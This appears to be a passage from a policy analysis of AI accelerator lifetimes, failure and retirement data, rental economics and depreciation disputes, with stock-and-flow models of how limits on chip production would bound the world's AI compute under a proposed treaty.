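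The fleet data fit the claim badly. If half of all chips failed within two years at a constant rate, Meta would have lost about 840 GPUs during the 54-day Llama 3 run, nearly four times its count of GPU and memory interruptions. Delta's A100s are a better test of whether failures come later, as the chips wear out. After almost two and a half years, the operators had replaced 4 of 448, although the claim implies that most should have failed or been close to failing. Their utilization was somewhat lower than the quote assumes, but that difference could explain the gap only if it changed the failure rate enormously.

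The claim is probably wrong about physical lifetime, though it may be closer to the truth about how soon some owners want newer chips. The draft treaty notes describe a life cycle of "only a few years", which these records also do little to support if it means that chips stop working by then.

### Newer chips

The records contain much less evidence about the chips that now provide most of the world's AI compute, because most of this hardware is too new for anyone to have seen how it ages. A B300 can draw twice as much power as an H100 and is often liquid-cooled. Liquid cooling may or may not offset the extra heat, and its pumps, seals and coolant can fail in ways that air cooling can't.

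*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 55 days, or about 76 GPU-years. Even if a fleet lost no chips in 76 GPU-years, the 95 percent interval for its annual loss rate would reach nearly 5 percent.

Memory errors are one reason for concern about newer chips. On Delta, the average time between uncorrectable memory errors was about 32 years for an A100 and 10 years for an H100. The H100 had 2.4 times as much memory but the same 512 spare rows. A Blackwell GPU can have 192 GB, twice as much as Delta's H100s, so the average would fall to about five years if the error rate per gigabyte stayed the same. Most of those errors would still be recoverable. Other parts improved between generations. The A100s had 3,857 errors in an onboard control processor and the H100s had three, although the H100s were observed for a much shorter period.

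### Spares and repair

Operators already plan for hardware failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 eight-GPU servers and kept four more in reserve to replace any that failed. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need about 5 percent spare capacity to stay available 99.9 percent of the time. Much of that capacity temporarily replaces machines that will return to service after a reset or repair.

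*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent, between 22 and 46 percent of the hardware would be lost in a year, so actual losses depend heavily on whether repair remains available.

If a production ban left owners with a 5 percent reserve of spare chips and no way to fix broken ones, the reserve would last about 11 years at Delta's pooled replacement rate, or 5 to 30 years given the confidence interval. It would last under seven months at the rate of GPU and memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run, if every interruption were the permanent loss of a chip.

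Repair could make the reserve last longer. On Titan, the corroded part was a resistor, and a ban on AI chips would not necessarily cover resistors. A failed logic die or memory stack is harder to replace because the factory joins them in one package. Owners could still take working parts from broken servers. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* also suggests lowering the clock speed of unreliable hardware or giving it shorter jobs.

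*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework during Titan's life. Oak Ridge could also draw on more than 10,000 newer cards, whereas owners under a ban on new production would have only the cards that already exist.

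## When owners stop using chips: evidence from fleets, accounts and rental prices

Owners often switch off working chips because electricity, floor space and technicians are limited, and a newer chip may do more with them. According to the H100e figures above, a kilowatt of A100s provides 0.8 H100e, a kilowatt of H100s 1.4 and a kilowatt of B300s 1.8. An owner with a fixed power supply could therefore more than double its computing power by replacing A100s with B300s, but would gain only about a quarter by replacing H100s with them.

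Other chips leave service because their maker stops supporting them. Without new drivers, a working chip gradually loses the ability to run current programs, and nobody fixes its security flaws. Nvidia announced in June 2022 that it would end support for the K80, a GPU from 2014. Google Cloud cited that announcement when it withdrew the K80 in May 2024.

### When a chip is worth running

The price an owner paid for a chip doesn't affect whether to keep running it, because switching it off won't bring the money back. Let $r$ be what the chip earns per hour, $c$ its running cost per hour, $w$ the power it takes up in kilowatts, and $m$ the hourly profit that each kilowatt could earn in its best other use. The owner gains by keeping the chip in use as long as

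$$r > c + w\,m$$

The best other use is usually a newer chip. Its purchase price does count, because the owner hasn't bought it yet. If the newer chip earns $r'$, costs $c'$ to run, takes up $w'$ kilowatts and has a purchase price of $k'$ per hour of expected use, then

$$m = \frac{r' - c' - k'}{w'}$$

If the owner can't get newer chips, or the building can't hold them, $m$ may be close to zero.

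Rental prices give a rough idea of what a chip earns. *Какая амортизация GPU?* ("What GPU depreciation?"), a 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures from Silicon Data, which tracks these prices. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and for close to $3 later in the year. The price of a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour and a B200 for $5.65, and a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips, or 0.8 kW for an A100, 1.4 kW for an H100 and 2 kW for a B200. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff, repairs and the building together cost twice as much as the electricity, running costs are 19 cents an hour for the A100, 34 cents for the H100 and 48 cents for the B200. A B200 bought for $37,000 and used for five years costs another 84 cents an hour, so it makes a profit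 of $4.33 an hour, or $2.16 per kilowatt. The table shows the lowest rent at which an owner should keep an older chip.

| Chip | If its power has no other use | If a new B200 could use its power |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.19 | $1.92 |
| H100 | $0.34 | $3.37 |

At $3 an hour, an H100 earns almost nine times its running cost, but slightly less than the same power would earn if used for a B200. This comparison favors the B200 because it counts only the $37,000 cost of the chip. If the server, networking and financing raised the total to about $60,000, keeping the H100 and replacing it would be equally profitable. At January's prices, replacement was clearly better, because the H100 had to earn $2.91 an hour to match it and earned about $2.

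The threshold for an A100 is ten times as high when a B200 could use the power as when nothing else could. Many A100s are in buildings where nothing else could use the power without major work. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, an air-cooled server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kW, and older data-center halls supply about 20 kW per rack. Nvidia's current Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kW and need liquid cooling. An owner would have to rebuild the hall's power and cooling to install them, so for now the choice is between renting out A100s and leaving the hall empty. CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip.

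### When the large clouds withdrew older chips

Cloud companies announce in advance when customers will lose access to a type of machine, and these notices are the best public record of how long chips stay in service. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, withdrew both the K80 and its successor, the P100, on September 6, 2023 (Microsoft, *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* and *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*). Microsoft set September 30, 2025 as the general withdrawal date for the V100, but extended it by five to nine months in some regions. Google Cloud kept the P100 until September 15, 2026, and plans to withdraw the T4, a smaller chip for running finished models, on August 1, 2027.

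| Chip | Launch year | Cloud | End of rental | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Azure | 2023 | 9 |
| K80 | 2014 | Google Cloud | 2024 | 10 |
| P100 | 2016 | Azure | 2023 | 7 |
| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud | 2026 | 10 |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure, most regions | 2025 | 8 |
| T4 | 2018 | Google Cloud | 2027 (planned) | 9 |
| A100 | 2020 | CoreWeave | 2029 or later (contract) | at least 9 |

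The last column overstates how long individual chips served, because cloud providers kept buying a model for years after its launch. Microsoft says the oldest machines in its first round of retirements launched in 2016, so Azure had rented them out for at most seven years. But a chip may stay in use after its withdrawal, since the owner may move it to internal work or sell it.

Google kept the P100 three years longer than Microsoft did. A physical limit on the chip's life can't easily explain that gap, so the companies' circumstances and choices probably do. Microsoft said it retired its oldest GPUs because newer ones were much better, with performance typically more than doubling with each generation. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* describes the 2026 withdrawal as an end of support.

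No large cloud provider appears to have begun withdrawing the A100. Shekhar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote in September 2025 that Microsoft had announced no retirement of its A100 machines. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server unless it failed, because "there's still demand for it", according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written news report. The trade site ServerNews, relaying a report by Data Center Dynamics, gives the same account.

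Garman's claim covers a short period. Nvidia had launched the A100 less than six years earlier, and Garman himself put a server's life at five to six years. He also gave a reason that has little to do with AI. Designers of newer chips have given up some numerical precision to make AI calculations faster, and some scientific customers who need that precision can't move to Blackwell.

Google's statement that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used is still the best evidence for longer lifetimes. ServerNews reports that Google was operating seven generations of TPU at once and turning some customers away. It also suggests that both executives may have wanted to calm investors who feared that expensive chips would be worthless in two or three years.

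### Accounting lives and the Burry dispute

Investors care about chip lifetimes because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years of accounts, a practice called depreciation. The number of years is the chip's accounting life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if its accounting life is four years and $5,000 a year if it is eight. The longer life raises reported profits by $5,000 in each of the first four years and lowers them by the same amount in each of the next four.

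In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of depreciating their equipment over too many years. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, the companies assume that GPUs last five or six years, while Nvidia now releases a new architecture roughly every year.

The companies and their supplier replied that old chips were still in use. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were running at full utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued that better software keeps old hardware productive. Jensen Huang said at Nvidia's conference in Berlin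 that software updates had extended the useful life of GPUs from about four years to eight or more. All four have a financial interest in customers and investors believing that old chips remain useful.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a chip is worth. Rajgopal separates what a chip will earn inside its owner's business (value in use), what a buyer would pay for it (exit value), and what the same computing capability would cost today (replacement value). New architectures arrive every year and drive down replacement value, which supports Burry. Full utilization is evidence of value in use, which supports the companies. Rajgopal's view is that "old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right"; an old chip can be in full use and still be worth far less than its owner's accounts imply.

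The accounts also don't prove when chips will leave service. An accounting life is management's forecast, and nobody can yet check a six-year forecast for chips bought in 2024. After six years, the company can keep running the chip with no further depreciation. The A100s in CoreWeave's contract could be an example, if the company bought any of them soon after launch. US rules require a company to write equipment down if the cash it expects from using and selling it is less than its book value. But companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, as Rajgopal explains, so profitable new chips can offset weak old ones in the same group.

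Burry could therefore be right about the accounts even if the chips stay in use for a decade. In the worked example, an H100 renting for $3 an hour would still cover its running cost after its rent fell by almost 90 percent. Its owner might have lost most of the investment, but would have no reason to switch the chip off unless something else could make better use of the power. For a government that wants to limit computing power, whether the chips keep running matters more than whether the investment paid off.

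Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to test how much an outsider can learn, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have and doesn't rent computing power to outsiders. The lack of rentals makes its accounts easier to read, but it also leaves no rental prices to show what its old chips earn. Purchase records can indicate how old a fleet would be if its owner had kept every chip. To learn how long the chips actually stay in service, an investor or inspector would also need to know how many from each year's purchases the company had switched off.

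Meta's case may soon become more complicated. In December 2026, Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *Google晶片版圖再下一城！* that Meta was considering selling computing power to outside customers and was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of Google TPUs for five years, although the lease terms could still change. A five-year lease suggests that both sides expect the chips to be useful for at least that long.

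### What happens when new chips are scarce

Under the rule for keeping a chip, service lifetimes depend on supply. If governments stopped production, users would compete for a fixed or shrinking stock of chips, which would tend to raise rents. Once owners had installed their last new chips, they would also have no newer ones to replace old chips with, so $m$ would fall toward zero. In the example, an A100 would then need to earn 19 cents an hour to stay in use, instead of $1.92.

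Software support could still end, but owners who couldn't buy replacements would have a strong reason to pay Nvidia to continue it or to maintain the drivers themselves. Chip lifetimes observed while production was growing therefore probably underestimate how long owners would keep chips under a ban. Physical failure would matter more, since owners would retire fewer working chips.

A ban might also reduce demand. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would control chips and also prohibit large training runs, so owners would lose some of their most demanding customers. Rents could then fall even with no new supply, but they would have to fall a very long way before owners switched off H100s to save on running costs.

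Rental prices in 2026 offer a partial test. H100 rents rose by up to half during the year, while B200 rents rose by 10 to 20 percent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* reports that A100 rents rose too. On CoreWeave's August earnings call, executives said that average prices for its older chips were at or above their level a year earlier, and by December the company had sold most of its capacity into 2027. Old chips gained value during a shortage, as we would expect from the argument. At least one owner committed to a longer service lifetime as a result, through the A100 contract into 2029.

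The test is only partial because nobody was restricting total production. Epoch AI's figures show additions growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the shortage arose because demand grew even faster or because data centers weren't ready. The iXBT article offers another explanation, that more efficient AI models keep old chips useful by getting more work out of the same hardware. Both explanations could be true, and rental prices can't distinguish between them. CoreWeave's evidence also comes from few contracts, since its finance chief said that only a very limited share of the fleet was up for renewal.

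Prices had fallen a year earlier. AWS cut the price of its A100s by a third in June 2025, according to ServerNews, yet Garman said eight months later that AWS hadn't retired any working ones. This fits the low running cost in the example, because a price cut of that size reduces an owner's profit without making the chip worth switching off.

Azure's service in China provides a weaker hint. Microsoft's global documentation lists June 30, 2026 as the last day for V100 machines in its China North 3 region, but the Chinese version lists June 30, 2027, which is 21 months after the general withdrawal. US export controls have made newer Nvidia chips harder to obtain in China, which could explain the longer service, but Microsoft gives no reason.

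### When power is scarce and new chips are not

Old chips are most likely to leave service early if owners have newer ones waiting and too little electricity to run both. Amazon may be in this position. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, seen by Business Insider, about racks of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which contain B300 chips. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion each month after that. Some sites lacked the power to run them, so Amazon put racks in warehouses. One team complained that there was no clear forecast for installing them.

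Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* gives prices of up to $6.5 million a rack. At that price, $5 billion would buy about 770 racks of 72 chips each, or about 55,000 chips (140,000 H100e). Only some of these went into storage, and TechSpot doesn't give a count.

Owners have more reason to replace old chips with new ones in storage than with new ones still on order, because they have already paid for the stored chips. If the B200s in the worked example were already in storage, their purchase price would no longer count, and each kilowatt could earn $2.58 an hour instead of $2.16. An H100 would then need to rent for $3.95 to be worth keeping. That is well above the 2026 price, so an owner who could install the B200s in the same building would do better to remove the H100s.

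Amazon apparently stored new racks while continuing to rent out A100s, although Garman's statement came six months before the August deliveries. This could be because the A100s are in older, air-cooled buildings, where switching them off would free electricity but a 120 kW liquid-cooled rack couldn't be installed. Owners may have more reason to switch off H100s and other recent chips, because some of them are in buildings that would be cheaper to convert.

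Under a control that only counts new chips, this pressure would continue and old chips would keep leaving the large clouds. A complete production ban would end the pressure once owners had installed their stored chips. They might replace some A100s and H100s before then, but afterward owners short of electricity would have no newer generation to switch to.

### Resale

A chip that one owner no longer wants may still be worth running for another. A large cloud company might need the power for Blackwell chips, while a university or small company with a few spare kilowatts has no such competing use for its power. Chips that leave the largest owners' fleets can therefore remain part of the world's stock.

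In 2026, a vendor called Core 4 Solutions listed a decommissioned supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million. It had 9,600 A100s in 300 racks. Tom's Hardware estimated that the A100s accounted for about $24 million of the value, or $2,500 each. A buyer who ran an A100 for three more years would pay about 10 cents an hour for the chip, plus 19 cents an hour to run it.

The whole system provides about 3,000 H100e, and its asking price is $19,000 to $20,000 per H100e. A new GB300 rack at $6.5 million costs about $36,000 per H100e. The old system needs more than twice as much electricity for the same computing power, but it's available without a waiting list. It may not sell at its asking price, however, and Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing between shortages and gluts.

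Some retired chips don't find a new owner quickly. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles used hardware, argues that operators should plan a chip's next use before they first install it, or they may end up with valuable equipment sitting idle. Her company would benefit from such planning, but idle chips also matter for counting chips, because they are no longer part of the installed base, yet someone could put them back into service.

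Resale also makes the stock harder to locate. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, the 9,600 A100s could complete a training run of $10^{24}$ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about eight days. An inspector could find them fairly easily if they stayed together in one building. But the seller could split them into 1,200 servers of eight chips each and sell six servers to each of 200 buyers. Each buyer would then own about 15 H100e, just under the 16 H100e that the proposal would allow outside monitored facilities.

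## How long limits on new chips take to bound total compute: a stock-and-flow calculation

Rough figures for the stock, its growth and the lifetimes of chips are enough to work out what a limit on new chips would do to the world's total computing power. Next year's stock equals this year's, minus the chips that owners retire, plus the chips that factories deliver:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - R_t + F_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the start of year $t$, and $R_t$ and $F_t$ are the retirements and deliveries during that year.

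Suppose every chip stays in use for exactly $L$ years. The chips that retire this year are then the ones that factories delivered $L$ years ago. If factories deliver the same amount $F$ every year, retirements eventually equal deliveries, and the stock settles at

$$S^* = F \times L$$

For example, if factories deliver 10 million H100e a year and chips last six years, the stock will settle at 60 million H100e, however large it was at the start.

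Owners could also retire a constant share $r$ of the stock each year, regardless of the chips' age. The stock then settles at $F/r$, which is ten years of production if $r$ is 10 percent.

### Four limits and what they do

The scenarios below are original calculations, not published forecasts. They assume that the amount of computing power added annually has long grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate since 2024 according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Each cohort (all the chips delivered in one year) therefore has 2.5 times the computing power of the one before it. If chips last six years, the starting stock has 1.66 times the computing power of last year's production.

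The calculation uses chip lifetimes of 3, 6 and 9 years. Three years is close to the "only a few years" in the draft treaty notes, but six to nine years better fits the dates when cloud companies withdrew older chips. The last column replaces the fixed lifetime with a 10 percent retirement rate. The calculation assumes that every manufacturer, including Huawei, obeys the limit, and it counts chips from delivery, even if they haven't been switched on.

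| Limit | Result | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years | 10% retire each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production halts | Stock left after 2 years | 64% | 98% | over 99% | 81% |
| | After 4 years | 0% | 84% | 99% | 66% |
| | After 5 years | 0% | 60% | 97% | 59% |
| | After 8 years | 0% | 0% | 60% | 43% |
| Production stays at last year's level | Final stock as a multiple of the starting stock | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
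| Total stock stays level | Long-run production as a share of last year's | 52% | 28% | 19% | 16% |
| Factories grow, inspectors count new chips | Older chips' share after 1 year | 36% | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| | After 2 years | 10% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| | After 3 years | 0% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 4.7% |

### Halting production

A halt to AI chip production is at least physically possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats it as the worst-case fallback, feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors would still have to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

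If chips last six years, 94 percent of the stock's computing power remains after three years of a halt, because the chips that retire in that time were made when production was tiny. The stock then falls to 84 percent after four years and 60 percent after five, and reaches zero in the sixth year, when the last and largest cohort retires.

The real stock at the end of 2025 was somewhat younger than the model assumes. Epoch AI's sales table adds up to about 0.3 million H100e for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023, compared with about 5 million for 2024 and 13 million for 2025. If production had halted at the end of 2025 and chips lasted six years, 92 percent of the stock would remain after four years and about 65 percent after five. The stock remaining after five years would be the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, slightly more than manufacturers had sold in total by the middle of that year. A complete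 five-year ban would therefore return the stock to about its level six months before the ban began.

The stock drops suddenly to zero because the calculation gives every chip the same lifetime. If 10 percent of the remaining chips were retired each year instead, the stock would be at 59 percent after five years, almost the same as in the six-year case, but still at 53 percent after six years and 35 percent after ten. It would take about 22 years to fall to a tenth of its original size. If a third of every cohort lasted three years, a third six years and a third nine years, the stock would fall to 88 percent after two years, 62 percent after four and 32 percent after six.

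Nobody has enough data on old accelerators to choose between these curves. A government could count on a halt to stop growth, but not to bring the total below a target by a particular date. For example, the stock would halve within three years without confiscation only if chips had the shortest lifetime in the table, which has the least evidence behind it.

### Freezing production at last year's level

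Freezing annual chip production at last year's level still lets total compute grow for years. Last year's production was far larger than any earlier year's, so each new cohort of chips replaces a much smaller one. If chips last six years, the stock grows by 60 percent in the first year, reaches 2.7 times its starting size after three years and levels off at 3.6 times after five.

If manufacturers kept adding chips at the 2025 rate, the stock would rise from 20 million to 78 million H100e if chips lasted six years, or to 117 million if they lasted nine. A freeze at that rate is therefore less restrictive when chips last longer. If 10 percent of the stock retired each year, it would reach only 3.2 times its starting size after five years but would continue to grow toward 6.4 times over the following decades.

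The result also depends heavily on what the rule freezes. A limit on spending would be much looser than a limit on computing power, because each dollar buys more computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, and with the same six-year lifetimes, five years of frozen spending would multiply the stock by about 12 instead of 3.6.

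That multiple assumes the trend continues, but the trend has been uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's newsletter uses a longer-run figure of about 30 percent a year, which would give a multiple of almost 8. It also points out that the stock can keep growing for years even if spending on compute stays flat.

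A limit on the amount of silicon would leave a similar gap. AI 2027's compute forecast assumes that chips of the same area become 1.35 times as powerful each year. If factories produced the same total area of AI chips every year, the stock's computing power would grow almost ninefold in five years. To hold that growth to 3.6-fold, the rule would have to cap the total computing power of each year's new chips, allowing fewer chips each time a faster generation arrived.

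Even then, the leading developers' computing power could grow faster than the total if they rented a larger share of it. If two of them together used 20 percent of the stock when the freeze began and eventually used all of it, their computing power would grow 18-fold, because the stock would grow by a factor of 3.6 and their share by a factor of five.

### Holding the total level

Total compute stays level if annual production averages the starting stock divided by the chips' lifetime. With a starting stock of 1.66 times last year's production and a six-year lifetime, that is 1.66/6, or 28 percent of last year's production. For the end-2025 stock of 20 million H100e, it is about 3.3 million H100e a year.

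Enforcing this average from the start would let the stock grow at first, because very few chips are due to retire in the early years. If chips last six years and production is held at 28 percent, the stock would reach 1.5 times its starting size by the fourth year. It would return to its original size in the sixth, when the largest cohort retired.

A rule that instead let factories replace only the chips that had just retired would keep the total constant. As a share of production in the year before the rule began, the allowance would be 1 percent in the first year, then 2.6, 6.4, 16 and 40 percent, and finally 100 percent in the sixth. The cycle would then repeat, because the replacements would retire in the order they arrived. Manufacturers would struggle to keep a plant and its workforce going through five years of low production so that it could run at full capacity in the sixth. Real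 retirements would be more spread out, but the early allowance would still be very small when most chips in the stock are almost new.

A government could choose the steady 28 percent and accept a temporary rise, or start lower and increase the limit over time. Either way, it would need to know how many chips were leaving service, which it couldn't learn from factory records. If it assumed three-year lifetimes and allowed 52 percent of last year's production, but chips actually lasted nine years, the stock would eventually settle at 2.8 times its starting size.

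### Share and absolute size

When inspectors count only new chips and production keeps growing, the uncounted share of the total stock shrinks quickly. If chips last six or nine years, that share falls to 40 percent after one year and about 6 percent after three.

Recent data fit the one-year figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit computing power, and the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Combined AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year") dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Chips sold by mid-2025 thus made up 38 percent of the total a year later, assuming none had been retired. The growth figure also implies a stock of about 31 million H100e in mid-2026. Three more months of growth at the usual rate would bring the stock to about 39 million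 in September, somewhat less than the earlier extrapolations of 43 to 45 million.

The older chips' share of capacity for running AI agents fell even faster. Li's measure of that capacity grew 4.6-fold, which left the chips from mid-2025 with 22 percent of the total. A GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, has eight times the estimated agent capacity of an H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller. The estimate leaves out software quality, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated throughput. The gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin should also be smaller, at about 2.2 times.

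The older chips' share of total compute would fall more slowly if production growth slowed. AI 2027 projects that limited wafer capacity will slow growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027. It also estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, so the stock of compute would eventually grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, the older chips would still make up about a fifth of the total after three years.

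The old stock hardly shrinks in absolute terms. With six-year lifetimes, 94 percent of its computing power is still in use after three years, whether factories keep adding chips or production halts.

Old chips can soon become a tiny share of the world's compute and still be dangerous because of the amount of compute they provide. Suppose inspectors at the end of 2025 had failed to account for 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the world's stock. If annual additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the total would reach about 340 million H100e by the end of 2028. The missing chips would then make up 0.06 percent of the stock, but their owner would still have 200,000 H100e.

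The share is the better measure for judging who can compete at the frontier or whether a global total is roughly right, but the absolute size matters when a rule tries to prevent an activity that needs a fixed amount of computing power. Barnett (2026) applies this to untracked hardware in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Most computing power is in a few large data centers, which makes tracking easier, but he warns that a large enough amount of untracked computing power could undermine restraint even if the tracked share were high.

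Running an existing model can take very little compute. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A production halt that left 60 percent of the stock in place after five years would not prevent such use. This is one reason he would rather stop governments and companies from training dangerous models than try to contain the models afterward.

### A training run on 1 percent of the stock

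The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. How long would 1 percent of the end-2025 stock take to repeat it? Assume that each of the 200,000 H100e has a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second and that the run achieves 40 percent of it:

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{200{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 6.25\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 72\ \text{days}$$

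The peak speed here is the H100's for 16-bit operations, and the 40 percent utilization is the value AI 2027 assumes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an 8-bit speed 1.98 times as high, so a developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit precision at the same utilization would need about 37 days. At 25 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the run would take 116 days. All of these times assume no interruptions.

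The harder assumption is that all of these chips work together. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in the world in February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1, had a capacity of 200,000 H100e. A site with 200,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts, assuming that a data center draws twice the power of its chips, and would be hard to hide. Two hundred sites with 1,000 untracked chips each would have the same computing power, but their owners would have to coordinate a training run across all of them.

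Barnett considers such distributed training one of the main ways small unmonitored clusters could get around a limit on training. If every site had to stay at the 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, the run would need 12,500 sites. Current techniques may not be good enough to train across that many, though research could change this. Barnett suggests responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or checking internet traffic for suspicious transfers, but he expects that competent adversaries could evade some of them.

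With a tenth of the hardware, 20,000 H100e, the same run would take about two years. The unseen stock therefore matters for a run of this size only if it is fairly large and fairly well connected. Far fewer chips are enough to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for three years after Grok 4, a frontier run would need 125 times as many operations as Grok 4 did, and the entire end-2025 stock would take about 90 days to complete it. A hidden fraction of the stock could not keep up with that growth, but it could still train a model of Grok 4's size, and better methods would make that model better than Grok 4. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so it may have missed runs larger than Grok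 4's.

### Better algorithms on a fixed stock

Barnett cites estimates that developers' improvements have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. That range is wide enough to change the conclusion about how long a limit on chips would be useful.

The table shows how many H100s could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 72 days, at each end of the range.

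| Years of progress | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 67,000 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 56 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 1 |

It would take about 11 years at the slow end, and three at the fast end, before one H100 could do the work of 200,000. The fast projection is hard to believe over several years, because it would require every large inefficiency in current training to disappear at a constant rate. Even the slow projection would more than offset chip retirement, since an owner who lost 10 percent of a fleet each year would need methods to improve by only 11 percent a year to compensate.

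With six-year lifetimes and a halt in production, the stock would fall from 84 to 60 percent of its original size between the fourth and fifth years, the steepest drop before the last cohort retired. Algorithms that became 1.4 times as efficient that year would offset this drop. If they became three times as efficient every year, the stock left after five years could do what 146 times the original stock could have done with the old methods, so the halt would not limit what developers could train even though it reduced their hardware.

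But those rates may not hold during a halt. Researchers measured them in years when computing power was growing quickly, and testing a new method takes a lot of computing power. AI 2027 projects that a leading company in 2027 would spend 35 percent of its compute on research experiments, compared with 20 percent on training runs and serving customers. If experiments are that important, a fixed stock would probably slow algorithmic progress. Nobody knows by how much, though a company short of chips would have a stronger incentive to use them efficiently.

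Barnett worries that models capable of automating AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, with no new training hardware. He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He expects those limits to be hard to verify, although the number of people who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small.

Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Because this measures price rather than computing power, it includes the effects of cheaper chips and any changes in sellers' profit margins. A halt would remove the part that comes from new chips, but the rest would still let an old fleet serve more users or run more copies of a model each year.

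A training limit meant to keep a certain level of capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve. Under threefold annual progress, a limit of $10^{24}$ operations would have to drop to about $4\times10^{22}$ after three years to be equally strict. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about a month at the 50 percent utilization and 8-bit speed used earlier for Scher and colleagues' limit. As the limit fell, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of old chips.

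### Published forecasts and the cost of delay

No published forecast of the stock assumes a ban, but forecasts can show how much hardware a ban would have to deal with. The next table, in millions of H100e, starts from the 20 million at the end of 2025 and compares AI 2027's forecast with three of the scenarios, all with six-year chip lifetimes.

| End of year | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | AI 2027 forecast | Additions frozen at 2025 level | Production halted at end of 2025 |
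|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 53 | 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 2027 | 134 | 100 | 46 | 20 |
| 2028 | 337 | no figure | 59 | 20 |

AI 2027 published its forecast of the chip stock in April 2025, and it has held up well so far. Its figure for the end of 2025 was only 10 percent below Epoch AI's later estimate, although it excludes weaker chips that Epoch AI includes. It projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The stock probably reached the forecast's end-2026 figure of 40 million H100e around October 2026, so the forecast now looks slightly low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave a looser estimate of two- to threefold growth for the year, which would mean 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026.

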